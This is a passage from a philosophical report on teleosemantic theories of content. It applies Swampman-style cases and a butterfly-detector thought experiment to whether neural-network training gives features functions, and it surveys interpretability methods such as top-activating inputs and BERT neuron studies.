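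In the park, the meaning of the firing would change at some point between the first few meals and the fourth day. Like a network whose weights no longer change, the detector can't learn, so its new function has to come from survival or reproduction. If the animal arrives with 270 units of energy and burns 90 a day apart from its lunges, it would starve in three days without wrappers. If it catches ten wrappers a day, it gains 90 units after the energy spent on lunging and breaks even. From the fourth day on, then, it is alive to lunge only because of earlier lunges at wrappers. The change can't come before the first few meals, because the first wrapper can't give the firing a new meaning before the animal eats it, and Shea also excludes benefits that come by a fluke.

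The meaning of the firing probably changes gradually. The cells still exist because butterflies fed earlier generations, and Shea's definition gives no point at which an old function ends. For a while, the lunge may serve both to catch butterflies and to get sugar, and the firing may mean something that covers both, such as "an edible yellow thing is there". The table compares this with a theory on which only selection over generations counts. "The copy" is the one made by lightning, which in this case appears in the park.

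| Which firing at a sugary wrapper? | Only selection over generations counts | Shea |
|---|---|---|
| The animal's first, after leaving the meadow | "Butterfly", so false | "Butterfly", so false |
| The same animal's, a week later | "Butterfly", so false | Something broader, and true |
| Its distant descendants' | Something true of wrappers | Something true of wrappers |
| The copy's first | Nothing | Nothing |
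| The copy's, a week later | Nothing | Something true of wrappers |

On Shea's theory, the copy's first firing has no content, which he admits is a drawback. He thinks the drawback is small, because a standard historical theory would deny the copy any content even after a long life of feeding itself. He doesn't apply the result to Swampman's conscious thoughts, which may have content from the start for some other reason.

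He keeps some history in his account because without it there is no difference between success and failure. He imagines two swamp systems. Catcher dependably catches moving objects. Misser just as dependably reaches slightly too far to one side, so that objects bounce off the edge of its hand. If success is whatever a system dependably does, then Misser succeeds when an object bounces off and fails on the rare occasion when it catches one. If an accident turns Catcher into Misser, Catcher has acquired a new task rather than gone wrong. A guided missile that always lands a kilometre north of its target would also count as a success. Bouncing is a failure only if catching objects benefited the system in the past.

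The philosopher Paul Griffiths has pointed out that survival can't explain every function. Males of several small Australian marsupials put so much effort into a single mating season that they greatly increase their risk of dying. This behaviour clearly has a function, but it isn't to keep the animal alive. Shea can reply that it helped earlier males to leave offspring, which his definition also counts.

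### Letting the future decide

Some theories base content on function but not on past selection. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* describes them as radical responses to Swampman. The philosophers John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed a forward-looking version, in which an effect is a function if it gives the organism a propensity to do well under natural selection. Griffiths and Bence Nanay have made related proposals. On this approach, Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat, because pumping blood will keep him alive. The animal's lunges at wrappers also have a function on its first day in the park, before it has eaten anything, if they will feed it and its young.

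Shea has two objections. The first is that too many effects would be useful in some circumstances or other. Suppose the animal lunges at a wrapper on Monday. If the factory stays open, lunging at wrappers will help it to raise young. If the factory closes on Tuesday and someone carries the animal back to the meadow, lunging at butterflies will help it instead. What the cells meant on Monday would then depend on what the factory's owners did on Tuesday, which would be strange. A defender could say that only Monday's probabilities matter, but must then say which surroundings to use to calculate them and how many generations ahead to look. If the right surroundings are those that the species evolved to deal with, the meaning depends on history again.

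Shea also argues that future benefits can't explain present behaviour. The butterflies the animal's ancestors ate help explain why it has those cells and why their firing leads to a lunge, but the wrappers it will eat next week don't cause the cells to fire today. A defender can correctly reply that a propensity is a present fact, not a future event, but the propensity of lunges to produce food still doesn't explain how the animal came to make them, unless such lunges have produced food before.

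### Present organisation decides

Demski thinks a thing means whatever it has been optimised to reflect, and he distinguishes two senses of "optimised". A thing is historically optimised if some process in its past optimised it. For example, a training algorithm optimised a large language model, people optimised the algorithm, and evolution optimised the people. A thing is structurally optimised if we can predict it well by assuming that it is good at something, whatever its past. For example, we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming that they are good ways to win. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised to match the world, because they fit it about as well as Davidson's do.

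The problem with the structural sense is that it counts accidents as meaningful. Atoms of gas pass through so many arrangements that somewhere in the universe, for a moment, some of them will spell out "1+1=2", which is true and looks like a message. One could object that "gas writes true sums" is a terrible hypothesis about gas in general. Demski replies, though he isn't sure, that we have to be able to consider things one at a time, and that the hypothesis fits that patch of gas at that moment very well. He treats the matter as a choice. Anyone who wants Swampman to have thoughts can use the structural sense and accept that the gas means something, and anyone who finds that absurd can use the historical sense.

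James Diacoumis, replying to the essay, tries to separate Swampman from the gas without appealing to history. He borrows the idea of a producer and a consumer from teleosemantics, but requires only that they play the right causal roles now. Swampman's eyes and brain produce states that other parts of him use to walk and talk. The gas has neither a producer nor a consumer, and if somebody reads "1+1=2" in it, the meaning is in the reader. This seems to be an improvement. The lightning-made copy of the butterfly animal also has a producer and a consumer, so its first firing can mean something.

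Its meaning is harder to determine. Diacoumis himself worries that several consumers might fit equally well if none of them has a history. Catcher and Misser are also a problem, since each has parts that produce states and parts that use them. A defender could look at more of the animal. If lunging stops when the stomach is full, and the body runs on what the stomach digests, then the present role of the lunge is to get food, and firing at dry paper is an error. That works for an animal with a normal appetite. But if a copy happened to have a strong and lasting appetite for dry paper, the only reason in its present organisation to call the appetite a defect would be that the animal will soon starve.

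Richmond uses Swampman to make a different argument, which doesn't assume that Swampman represents anything. Suppose Davidson goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither team knows which man it has. Both teams measure memory and reaction times, scan brains and model how their man finds his way around. Richmond can't think of any respect in which the second team's explanations would be worse. If they wouldn't be, explanations that mention representations don't need selection history to succeed. And if a scientific concept should contain only what its explanatory job requires, the concept of representation shouldn't include selection history.

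Richmond's argument avoids Millikan's reply about real kinds. Experiments with cardboard prey remove one feature at a time to see whether the animal still snaps, and nobody rejects them on the grounds that cardboard isn't prey. Richmond removes history in the same way, to see whether the explanation still works.

Shea could answer that Swampman soon acquires a history, but Richmond suggests studying him before he does. And if a morning of history does as well as millions of years of evolution, it is hard to see what evolution added to the explanation. Shea could also say that without any history there are no successes to explain. But a scientist can ask how a creature gets from one place to another more often than it would by chance, without first deciding whether arriving counts as a success.

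Richmond's argument is convincing about how a mechanism works. Two teams that studied the butterfly animal and its copy would find the same cells and predict the same lunges. Their answers would differ only if someone asked why those cells are connected to lunging rather than, say, hiding. The team studying the animal could answer that butterflies fed its ancestors, but the only explanation for the copy is the lightning that created it. Richmond accepts that history matters to such questions but doesn't count them as part of representational explanation. Artiga in effect does count them, by treating the bats in a cricket's past as part of what its nerve cell means. So they disagree about which questions a representation is supposed to help answer, which the Swampman case can't settle.

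### No deeper fact decides

The other possibility is that beyond a certain point there is nothing to find out. Most people would say this of the two-bitser. Its states have only derived meaning, like the sign "%", so if its users haven't decided what it is for, further investigation won't help. When Dennett brought up vending machines in a discussion with Fodor, Fodor called them irrelevant because human thoughts, unlike the states of a coin checker, have a meaning of their own.

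Dennett argues that if a robot's states have only derived meaning because we built it for our own purposes, then so do ours. In his example, you have yourself frozen until 2401 and build a robot to protect your capsule. You can't foresee every danger, so the robot has to find energy, make plans, learn from mistakes and form alliances with other people's robots. Natural selection likewise built us as what Richard Dawkins calls "survival machines" for our genes. You had intentions from which the robot's states could borrow their meaning, though, while natural selection has none. Biologists can still work out what an organ is for, but if the evidence supports two answers equally well, Dennett concludes that neither is the real one.

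Dennett imagines people who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes, which so far has always been methane. One day a visitor shows them acetylene, another gaseous hydrocarbon, and they call it glug too. Nothing they have done or would do shows whether "glug" meant methane or any gaseous hydrocarbon. He thinks the question has no answer until they learn some chemistry and start using the word in one way or the other.

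This view suits the park well because we don't need to find the day on which the meaning changed while wrappers gradually replace butterflies as the animals' food. It still allows some interpretations to be better than others. For example, many animals have cells that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. In nature, almost all such patterns are other animals facing the viewer, so Dennett, following the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, reads the response as roughly "someone is looking at you". On this reading, a response to a church front is a false alarm. The reading is good because it explains why a fish would turn and get ready to flee when it sees such a pattern.

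One objection to Dennett is that the interpreters' own thoughts need a meaning too. His best answer is that natural selection favoured some designs for particular reasons long before anyone could state those reasons, so interpreters have something to be right about. But that brings him close to Millikan, who also accepts that evolution leaves some purposes undetermined. Another objection is that people seem to know directly what they mean. Kripke finds it bizarre to suppose that he must form hypotheses about what he means by "plus". Dennett thinks we have to give up this confidence if we are products of natural selection. Even if this objection succeeds for people, it does not apply to the butterfly detector, which has no such confidence about what its states mean.

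Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), reaches a similar view by looking at how scientists use content. One of her examples is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision. It takes in the brightness at each point of the retinal image, smooths it, and calculates how sharply it changes from place to place. The filter would make the same calculation in an ear, or on a planet where light behaved differently. Egan calls the numbers it works with its mathematical content. When vision scientists say that a later stage represents the edges of objects, they are adding cognitive content, which connects the calculation to the question they set out to answer, how we see what is where. She calls cognitive content an "intentional gloss" on the theory, not part of the theory proper.

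She imagines a visual mechanism that responds to edges on Earth to show how much depends on the audience. An identical mechanism on another planet responds to shadows, because light behaves differently there, and helps its owner see just as well. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows. Readers on each planet then need an appendix explaining what edgedows have to do with seeing.

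In the same way, a biologist in the meadow would say that the detector represents butterflies, and one in the park would say wrappers. A book for both could say "butterfly or wrapper", but it would explain less to either reader. On Egan's view, misrepresentation also depends on which task we are explaining. If the detector fires at dry paper, that is an error when we are explaining how the animal feeds, but not when we are explaining how it picks out yellow flutter. The content the biologists choose still has to fit how the animal uses the firing and what is around it.

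Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends content as part of the theory proper, and accepts Egan's own conditions for including it. Scientists must tell states apart by their content, in such a way that a change of content would change the system itself, and some natural relation must fix the content, not the convenience of readers. Heemskerk argues that a 2017 study of face cells in macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets both conditions. Chang and Tsao described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the colour and texture of the skin. They modelled a cell's response as

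*f*₁*c*₁ + *f*₂*c*₂ + ... + *f*₅₀*c*₅₀,

where the *f*s describe the face and the *c*s describe how strongly the cell responds to each aspect of it. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Both kinds perform the same calculation, so, Heemskerk argues, the researchers must be telling them apart by what they represent.

Egan could reply that the cells have different *c*s, which is a mathematical difference. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle determines those numbers. They come from how the cells respond to actual faces, and without that connection they wouldn't help explain face recognition. This shows that the theory needs facts about the world outside the brain. But Egan already includes such facts in the theory proper, as long as they are about which states regularly occur with which conditions. Such a regularity can have exceptions, but it can't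 be false in the way a representation can, so she could accept everything Chang and Tsao found and still call "represents shape" a gloss.

Heemskerk's account of what fixes the content is more useful for the detector. He counts only what later stages of the brain can extract from a cell's activity, because researchers can often work out more from it than the rest of the brain can. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces accurately from the activity of about 200 cells, but the hypothesis that the macaque's brain does the same needs further tests. For the butterfly detector, this standard gives the same content as Neander's theory. The rest of the animal's brain can learn from the firing that something yellow is fluttering, but nothing about butterflies or sugar, so the firing means the same in the meadow and in the park.

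## Does training give a network's features a normal trigger?

The butterfly feature in the image network has no ancestors and never obtained food by detecting butterflies. If a state's meaning depends on past selection, the feature can mean "yellow butterfly" only if training counts as selection or plays the same role. The training method, gradient descent, repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. After thousands of such steps, the weights have their present values because similar values reduced errors on earlier photographs. This resembles the explanation that animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts helped them survive by pumping blood.

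### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Dretske thought that learning could give a state a function without help from evolution. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he describes animals with internal states that happen to indicate something useful. Rewards strengthen the link between such a state and a movement because of what the state indicates, and so the state acquires the function of indicating it. If we replace rewards with reductions in error, this fairly describes how a feature comes to influence a network's output.

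Weights don't reproduce, but Garson (2016) argues in *A generalized selected effects theory of function* that things can have functions without reproducing. On his theory, a trait's function is the activity that helped its bearer out-reproduce or outlast others in a population.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply selection theories to the programs behind chatbots. They argue that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in reducing error during training. The one crucial difference they see from evolution is that mutations are random, while weights move directly towards lower error. But they don't think this matters, because both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also counts gradient descent as selection, with low error in place of high fitness,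 but not as natural selection. It acknowledges that the variation is biased but treats this as a minor problem.

A mathematical result supports their view. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a single network whose weights undergo small random mutations. Each mutation is kept with a probability that depends on how it changes the error. If the mutations are small enough, the weights follow the same path as in gradient descent with random noise added. It would be odd if blind trial and error could give a feature a function but gradient descent, which leads to nearly the same weights, could not.

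That result needs only one network, whereas Garson's definition requires a population. One could look for the population inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats a network's random initial weights as the variation, and gradient descent as a strong, highly directed force that amplifies the useful patterns among them. According to *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019), a training step strengthens the paths from useful features to the output, and these features can then become parts of more complex ones.

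For example, suppose two units feed the "butterfly" output of a new network through weights of zero, so the output is 0.5 for every photograph. The program shows the network ten photographs with a butterfly and ten without. The first unit happens to fire at nine of the butterflies and one of the other pictures, while the second fires at five of each. When a unit fires at a butterfly, the output is 0.5 too low, so the program raises the unit's weight by 0.5 times the step size. When it fires at any other picture, the program lowers the weight by the same amount. With a step size of 1, the first unit's weight therefore rises by (9 − 1) × 0.5 = 4, and the second unit's by (5 − 5) × 0.5 = 0.

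The two units also compete, because once the first has made the output more accurate, less error remains for the second to correct. That seems close enough to Garson's definition, except that the second unit stays in the network with little or no influence, whereas a badly adapted animal would disappear. Training therefore selects a feature's connections more clearly than the feature itself.

### Two units with the same training

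Even if training is selection, we still have to find out what it selected for. Suppose a unit receives short video clips that people have labelled "butterfly" or "no butterfly". Let *y* be 1 if something yellow flutters in the clip and 0 otherwise, and let *s* be 1 if something has the shape of a butterfly. The unit's output is

*p* = σ(*ay* + *bs* − 4),

where *a* and *b* are its weights, the 4 is fixed, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the training clips, yellow flutter and butterfly shape always occur together, so *y* = *s* every time.

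Let *t* be 1 if the label is "butterfly" and 0 otherwise. With the usual measure of error for yes-or-no labels, the gradient (the rate at which the error changes as a weight increases) is (*p* − *t*)*y* for *a* and (*p* − *t*)*s* for *b*. Since *y* = *s*, the two gradients are equal, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount and *a* − *b* stays what it was before training.

Suppose one unit starts with weights (0, 0) and another with (2, −2). Both output 0.02 for the first butterfly, because only the sum of the weights matters when *y* = *s*. With a step size of 1, the weights become (0.98, 0.98) and (2.98, −1.02), and both units output 0.12 for the next butterfly. Their errors and weight changes stay the same throughout training, so if training stops when the weights sum to 6, the units end with weights (3, 3) and (5, 1).

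| What is in the clip | Unit with weights (3, 3) | Unit with weights (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow butterfly | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Fluttering yellow leaf | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| White butterfly | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| None of these | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If a unit counts as firing when its output is above 0.5, the second unit fires at leaves and the first doesn't. Training added 3 to each weight in both units, so it doesn't explain this difference. The second unit's stronger response to colour comes from its random starting weights.

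Cappelen and Dever discuss real differences of this kind in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They imagine a network called StopSignDetector, which has learned to tell photographs of stop signs from other photographs. It responds to some property S of the pictures, which nearly all the stop signs in training had and nearly all the other pictures lacked. If chance plays a part in training, two networks trained on the same photographs can classify new ones slightly differently, so Cappelen and Dever conclude that the two detect different properties. They are right about the networks' causal profiles, but if content depends on selection, the units with weights (3, 3) and (5, 1) should have the same content, because the same clips shaped them in the same way.

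Training doesn't determine whether that content is "yellow fluttering thing", "butterfly-shaped thing" or "thing that is both". It didn't favour responding to colour over responding to shape in the second unit, so a theory like Neander's, on which a state represents what the system has the function of responding to, doesn't favour yellow flutter either. Random mutation wouldn't help, since *a* − *b* would drift up and down with no pressure in either direction. Similarly, animals with cells like the first unit and animals with cells like the second would do equally well in a meadow with no leaves. Gradient descent therefore leaves the same indeterminacy that biologists already face with frogs and toads.

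Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which reduces the difference. If each step removes a thousandth of each weight, a difference of 4 falls to about 1.5 after 1,000 steps. However, this evens out the weights whatever *y* and *s* stand for, so it is not evidence that training favoured shape over colour.

A single clip of a leaf labelled "no butterfly" can do more. Here *y* = 1, *s* = 0 and *t* = 0, so the step lowers *a* and does not change *b*. The first unit's *a* drops by 0.27 and the second's by 0.73, and their outputs for a leaf fall to 0.22 and 0.57. With enough leaves, training does select for responding to shape, and it does so more strongly in the unit that responds more to leaves.

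Researchers therefore have an advantage over biologists, who can't check what flew through the meadow a million years ago. Anyone with the training data can check whether it included leaves, or add some and retrain the network. In the image network described at the start of this report, the feature fired at 30 yellow leaves in the training photographs. Training on the labels pushed against those firings, but not enough to stop them. No photograph showed yellow paper, so training never pushed against firing at paper, which is also an error if the feature means "yellow butterfly".

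### Does a single feature have a function?

Training adjusts the network to reduce the error in its final answer, and nobody checks the butterfly feature separately. This isn't a strong objection by itself, because natural selection also acts on whole animals, and their hearts still have a function. Gradient descent is in one way more precise than natural selection, since it calculates for each weight how the error would change if that weight alone moved slightly.

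The designers' intentions don't help much in identifying a feature's function. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking first to designers' intentions for an AI system's purpose, although they also consider whatever counts as survival for the system, and the goals of people and system together. The designers of an image network want it to label photographs correctly, but they don't usually plan for a butterfly feature in a middle layer and may not know that there is one. If the feature has a function, that function probably comes from training.

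However, some features respond to butterflies even though training didn't select them for it. Suppose one unit already brings the network's output to 0.99 for every butterfly. Training then gives a second unit that fires at the same photographs a push of only 0.01 per butterfly, a fiftieth of what it would give if the output were still 0.5. If the second unit responded to butterflies by chance, training did almost nothing to produce or preserve that response. The two units have the same causal profile, but only the first clearly has the function of detecting butterflies.

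This makes correlation weak evidence of function, especially in large networks. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues showing that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and any property a researcher might look for. Landau and Keren therefore ask researchers to identify which states carry content and to explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task. They draw on Shea's view that learning can give a state a function, so they don't think a network lacks content just because it didn't evolve.

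Training can also select a feature for a mixture of triggers. Suppose unit 1 fires with strength 1 at butterflies and at school buses, while unit 2 fires with strength 1 at school buses only. Later layers calculate

butterfly = unit 1 − unit 2,

bus = unit 1 + unit 2 − 1.

With these two units, the network correctly outputs 1 for "butterfly" and 0 for "bus" when shown a butterfly, and the reverse when shown a bus. If unit 1 stopped firing at buses, the network would no longer detect them. Unit 1 therefore has two normal triggers, and its firing at a bus is not a mistake. "Butterfly or bus" is a reasonable description of its content. This description avoids the disjunction problem because it includes only triggers that helped to reduce the training error, so if unit 1 also fires at a scrap of paper, that firing is still a mistake.

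In this example, unit 1 has a function only because later layers use its output. Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that teleosemantics explains what a state means once a system already uses it to guide what the system does, but not how a system first comes to use its states this way. Wu thinks a network's activations may be only "statistical encodings", which compress regularities in the training data. A full representation would also have to stand for something, guide later processing because of what it stands for, and be capable of error by the system's own standards, not just an observer's.

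Training offers an account of how later layers begin to use a unit's activation. In a new network, they already do something with it, though nothing useful. As training strengthens the connection from a potentially useful unit, it also adjusts the unit's incoming weights, so producer and consumer develop together, as Millikan thinks they do in evolution. Wu could reply that this explains only how a useful encoding arises. But nothing more seems to happen in the butterfly animal, whose cells fire and set off a lunge. If later processing must be sensitive to content in some richer sense, the animal's detector probably fails that requirement too, so the requirement doesn't show that evolution provides something training lacks.

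### Butterflies or the word "butterfly"

In the meadow, a butterfly fed the animal whether or not anybody called it a butterfly. In training, firing at a photograph reduces the error only if the label says "butterfly", and a moth mislabelled "butterfly" works just as well. If a state means whatever had to be the case for its use to succeed, the feature seems to mean "photograph with the label 'butterfly'". But Artiga's rule for animals favours the property that explains why the others occur together. It would therefore favour "butterfly", because butterflies explain why people chose the label, which doesn't itself explain the wings.

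The worry is greater for language models. A language model receives text in short pieces called tokens and calculates how probable each possible next token is. Training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the internal states of such a model can be about anything except text. The title refers to vectors, the lists of numbers the model works with, and to an older problem from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, where each entry leads only to more Chinese words.

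Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a process such as learning or evolution selected it for carrying that information. They think language models meet the first condition, because people who encounter the world wrote the text the models were trained on. This connection to the world is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium even though they have only heard or read about it.

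The second condition is harder to meet. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) agrees with the philosopher Patrick Butlin's earlier argument that predicting the next word concerns only relations between words. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A model trained on that language could presumably predict it very well, so success at prediction doesn't require internal states about the world.

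This shows that prediction doesn't guarantee such states, but they may still arise. A detector for yellow flutter could have evolved in a meadow with yellow moths and no butterflies, yet the actual detector can still be about butterflies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that keeping track of the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it. Some grasp of physics, for example, would help a model continue a physics textbook.

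Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Nobody gave the model the rules or described the board to it. Li and colleagues trained separate programs to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations, and these programs were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers changed the activations to match a different board position, the model's predictions changed accordingly. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such a model has two functions. Its immediate function is to predict the next token, which it does through a second function, predicting legal moves. The second function requires states about the board.

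Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the board. Text about butterflies doesn't determine where any butterflies are. Suppose a language model has a feature that fires on "the monarch settled on the milkweed" but not on a passage about a swimmer's butterfly stroke. The feature doesn't simply track the word "butterfly", since the first text lacks the word and the second contains it. It helps the model predict words like "wings" and "nectar", and it helps just as much when the monarch is in a fairy tale or the writer is lying. For the feature to reduce the model's error, the passage had to be about a butterfly, but no actual butterfly had to be there. The feature's normal trigger is therefore text about a butterfly, and the feature is wrong if it fires on the passage about the swimmer.

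### When the raters are right

Most chatbots go through another stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, that could connect their states more closely to the facts. People rank several answers to the same question by standards such as honesty and harmlessness. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the chatbot the function of saying true things. A feature that helps it do this can then have the function of carrying information about the world, and can misrepresent the world.

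Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage could make the difference between meaning and no meaning. Most of what makes language models impressive comes from the earlier training on text. (He thinks a chatbot's text can still be meaningful, because it uses words from a language that already exists.) But the size of the stage doesn't seem decisive. If Garson is right, a feature gains a new function if further training keeps it because it helps to produce true answers, even if it developed earlier for another reason. The training must play a part in keeping the feature, so one that survives only because no training step affected it gains no new function.

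Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training is selection, but asks what it selects for. A frog's detector evolved because it helped frogs eat, so the world determined which detectors lasted, whereas a chatbot's states last if they help it produce text that people approve of. Even when a rater checks whether an answer is true, the model receives only a number. On Cojocariu's view, the model is connected to the world only through the rater.

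The score does depend on the world, though. If a rater looks out of the window to check whether there is a butterfly in the garden, the answer "yes" gets a high score because there is one. The objection is stronger where raters are wrong. Suppose they judge 95 of 100 answers correctly and share a false belief about the other five. A state that follows their beliefs fits all 100 scores, while one that follows the facts fits only 95, so training favours the first if both are available. This is the same problem as the mislabelled moth, and it affects any training that relies on people's judgements.

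It also raises a difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière. They conclude that training gives CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, no function concerning the world, because it learns only which captions go with which images. But people usually write captions to describe what is in the picture, just as raters approve of answers because they think them true. If human judgement can connect a chatbot's features to the world, it should also be able to connect CLIP's features and the butterfly feature, which was trained on labels that people chose by looking for butterflies.

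Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their language soon adapts, because "outside" now means a deadly vacuum, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu concludes that the model was never connected to the world, only to text about a world. But the butterfly animal didn't adapt either when it moved to the park, and on a historical theory that is why its firings at paper were errors. A state that keeps its old meaning in a new place will often be wrong there. If failing to adapt showed that a state had no connection to the world, the animal's detector would have had no such connection even in the meadow.

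Some models learn from what happens in the world and not only from people's judgements. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Hill and colleagues (2020) in a simulated three-dimensional world. A program saw unfamiliar objects, was given names for them such as "dax", and was then rewarded for picking up the one an instruction named. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot models that learn from images, language and movements together. If a robot learned to catch yellow butterflies, and each step of its training depended on whether one was in its net, its butterfly feature would have much the same kind of history as the animal's.

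Having a body isn't enough to give a network's features new functions. In a system called SayCan, a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into a series of steps that a robot carries out. If the robot drops the apple, nothing in the language model changes, so the robot's successes and failures don't give the model's features any new function.

### Training again, or not at all

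Developers often train a network for one purpose and then retrain it for another. Cappelen and Dever imagine a bank whose network learns to predict which borrowers will fail to repay their loans. The bank then realises that some mistakes cost more than others, and retrains the network to keep the bank's losses as low as possible. The network may now make more mistakes about who will repay, because it has become sensitive to different patterns.

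Something similar could happen to the butterfly feature. Suppose the city wants to find litter, and its engineers add a "litter" output to the network. They leave the feature's own incoming weights as they are and train only its connection to the new output, using the photographs on which it fires at 50 butterflies and 950 scraps of paper. If the output starts at 0.5, the total push on that connection is

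950 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = 450,

so the connection quickly becomes strong. The feature now has two consumers. For the "butterfly" output, 950 of its 1,000 firings are errors. For the "litter" output, only the 50 firings at butterflies are. We could say that the feature has two contents, or that it has none of its own and only the two connections do.

If the engineers remove the "butterfly" output and train all the weights, the feature will respond more to paper and less to butterflies. Most philosophers who count only recent selection would then say that it means "litter" or "yellow paper", just as a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. But no particular training step makes the change, and during a long retraining, butterflies and paper may both have shaped the feature's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of AI systems may not match human concepts at all, because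 the systems' training and standards of success are so unlike ours. A feature shaped for different purposes by several rounds of training seems likely to have such a content.

A model's weights usually stay fixed after a company releases it, so gradient descent can't give its features new functions during use. The features keep the functions they already have, just as the butterfly animal's cells have a function although they can't learn.

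Tasks that a model learns from a prompt are a less clear case. In one experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model the names of some colours, each with its amounts of red, green and blue. The model then gave roughly the right amounts for colours that weren't among the examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research suggesting that such learning works like gradient descent carried out in the activations, with no change to the weights. They argue that a prompt can therefore give the model a new function that lasts only as long as the task.

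The simpler explanation that training selected a general way of using examples may be enough. This method would apply to whatever colours the prompt contains, much as the rule behind the honeybees' dance covers places no bee has visited. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it predicted those games just as well as the others. Its states can therefore be about boards that were not in its training data, even though its weights no longer change.

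## What do researchers measure when they say what a feature means?

Interpretability researchers usually start with a trained network and measure what activates a feature, what they can infer from its activation, or what changes when they alter the feature. They rarely check the training data or retrain the network to find the feature's normal trigger.

The word "feature" causes some confusion because researchers use it both for a part of the network and for the thing that part stands for. A "curve feature", for example, may be a neuron or a curve. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend the philosophical distinction between the vehicle of a representation, such as a neuron or a direction, and its content. The butterfly feature is a vehicle, and whether its content is "butterfly" is a separate question.

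The table lists five common methods, with the theory of content that would best justify using each.

| Method | What it reads | Closest theory of content |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the inputs that activate a feature most | The strongest triggers in one collection of inputs | The crude causal theory |
| Training a probe | Information that a simple classifier can extract | Informational theories such as Dretske's |
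| Training a sparse autoencoder | Patterns that recur among the activations | None, because it finds vehicles and not contents |
| Having a language model write a label | Usually the strongest triggers, sometimes also effects on the output | The crude causal theory |
| Removing or amplifying a feature | Effects on later layers and on the output | Theories based on the consumer, such as Millikan's, without the history |

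None of these methods measures selection. Removing or amplifying a feature comes closest, because it shows how later layers use the feature, but it doesn't show why training connected the feature to those layers in that way.

### The strongest triggers

The simplest method is to run the network on a large collection of inputs, sort them by how strongly they activate the feature, and look at the top ten or twenty. If these have something in common, the researcher names the feature after it. This method covers only a small part of the feature's causal profile, and which part it covers depends on the collection.

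Suppose a researcher looks at ten equally strong firings of the butterfly animal's detector. The chance that all ten are responses to butterflies in the meadow is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent, and the chance that all ten are responses to scraps of paper in the park is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Two careful researchers, one in each place, could easily label the same cells "butterfly" and "paper".

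In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran it on 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at which sentences most strongly activated particular neurons in its last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those asking what a song means. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, it responded most to sentences that report an event on a certain date, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In a collection of online novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking things out of coats and briefcases.

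Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's strongest triggers or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the strongest-trigger sets for 25 randomly chosen neurons, but in only 14 per cent of the random sets. So the patterns were real, but they changed from one collection to another, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

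The annotators also looked at the top sentences for 33 random directions, each a random mixture of all the neurons, and found a pattern in 82 per cent of those sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. If we treat each sentence's activations as a point in space, similar sentences lie close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction within a region are therefore similar to one another. Training did not shape these random directions, so a clear pattern among a feature's strongest triggers is poor evidence that the feature has a selected function.

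A theory based on selection would at least give a reason to prefer some collections to others. Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books, so the Wikipedia passages and the novels resemble the text that shaped neuron 221, while the Quora questions are more like the city park. The theory would therefore rule out songs as the neuron's meaning, but it would not settle whether the neuron means dated events or people taking things out of their coats.

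### Probes and sparse autoencoders

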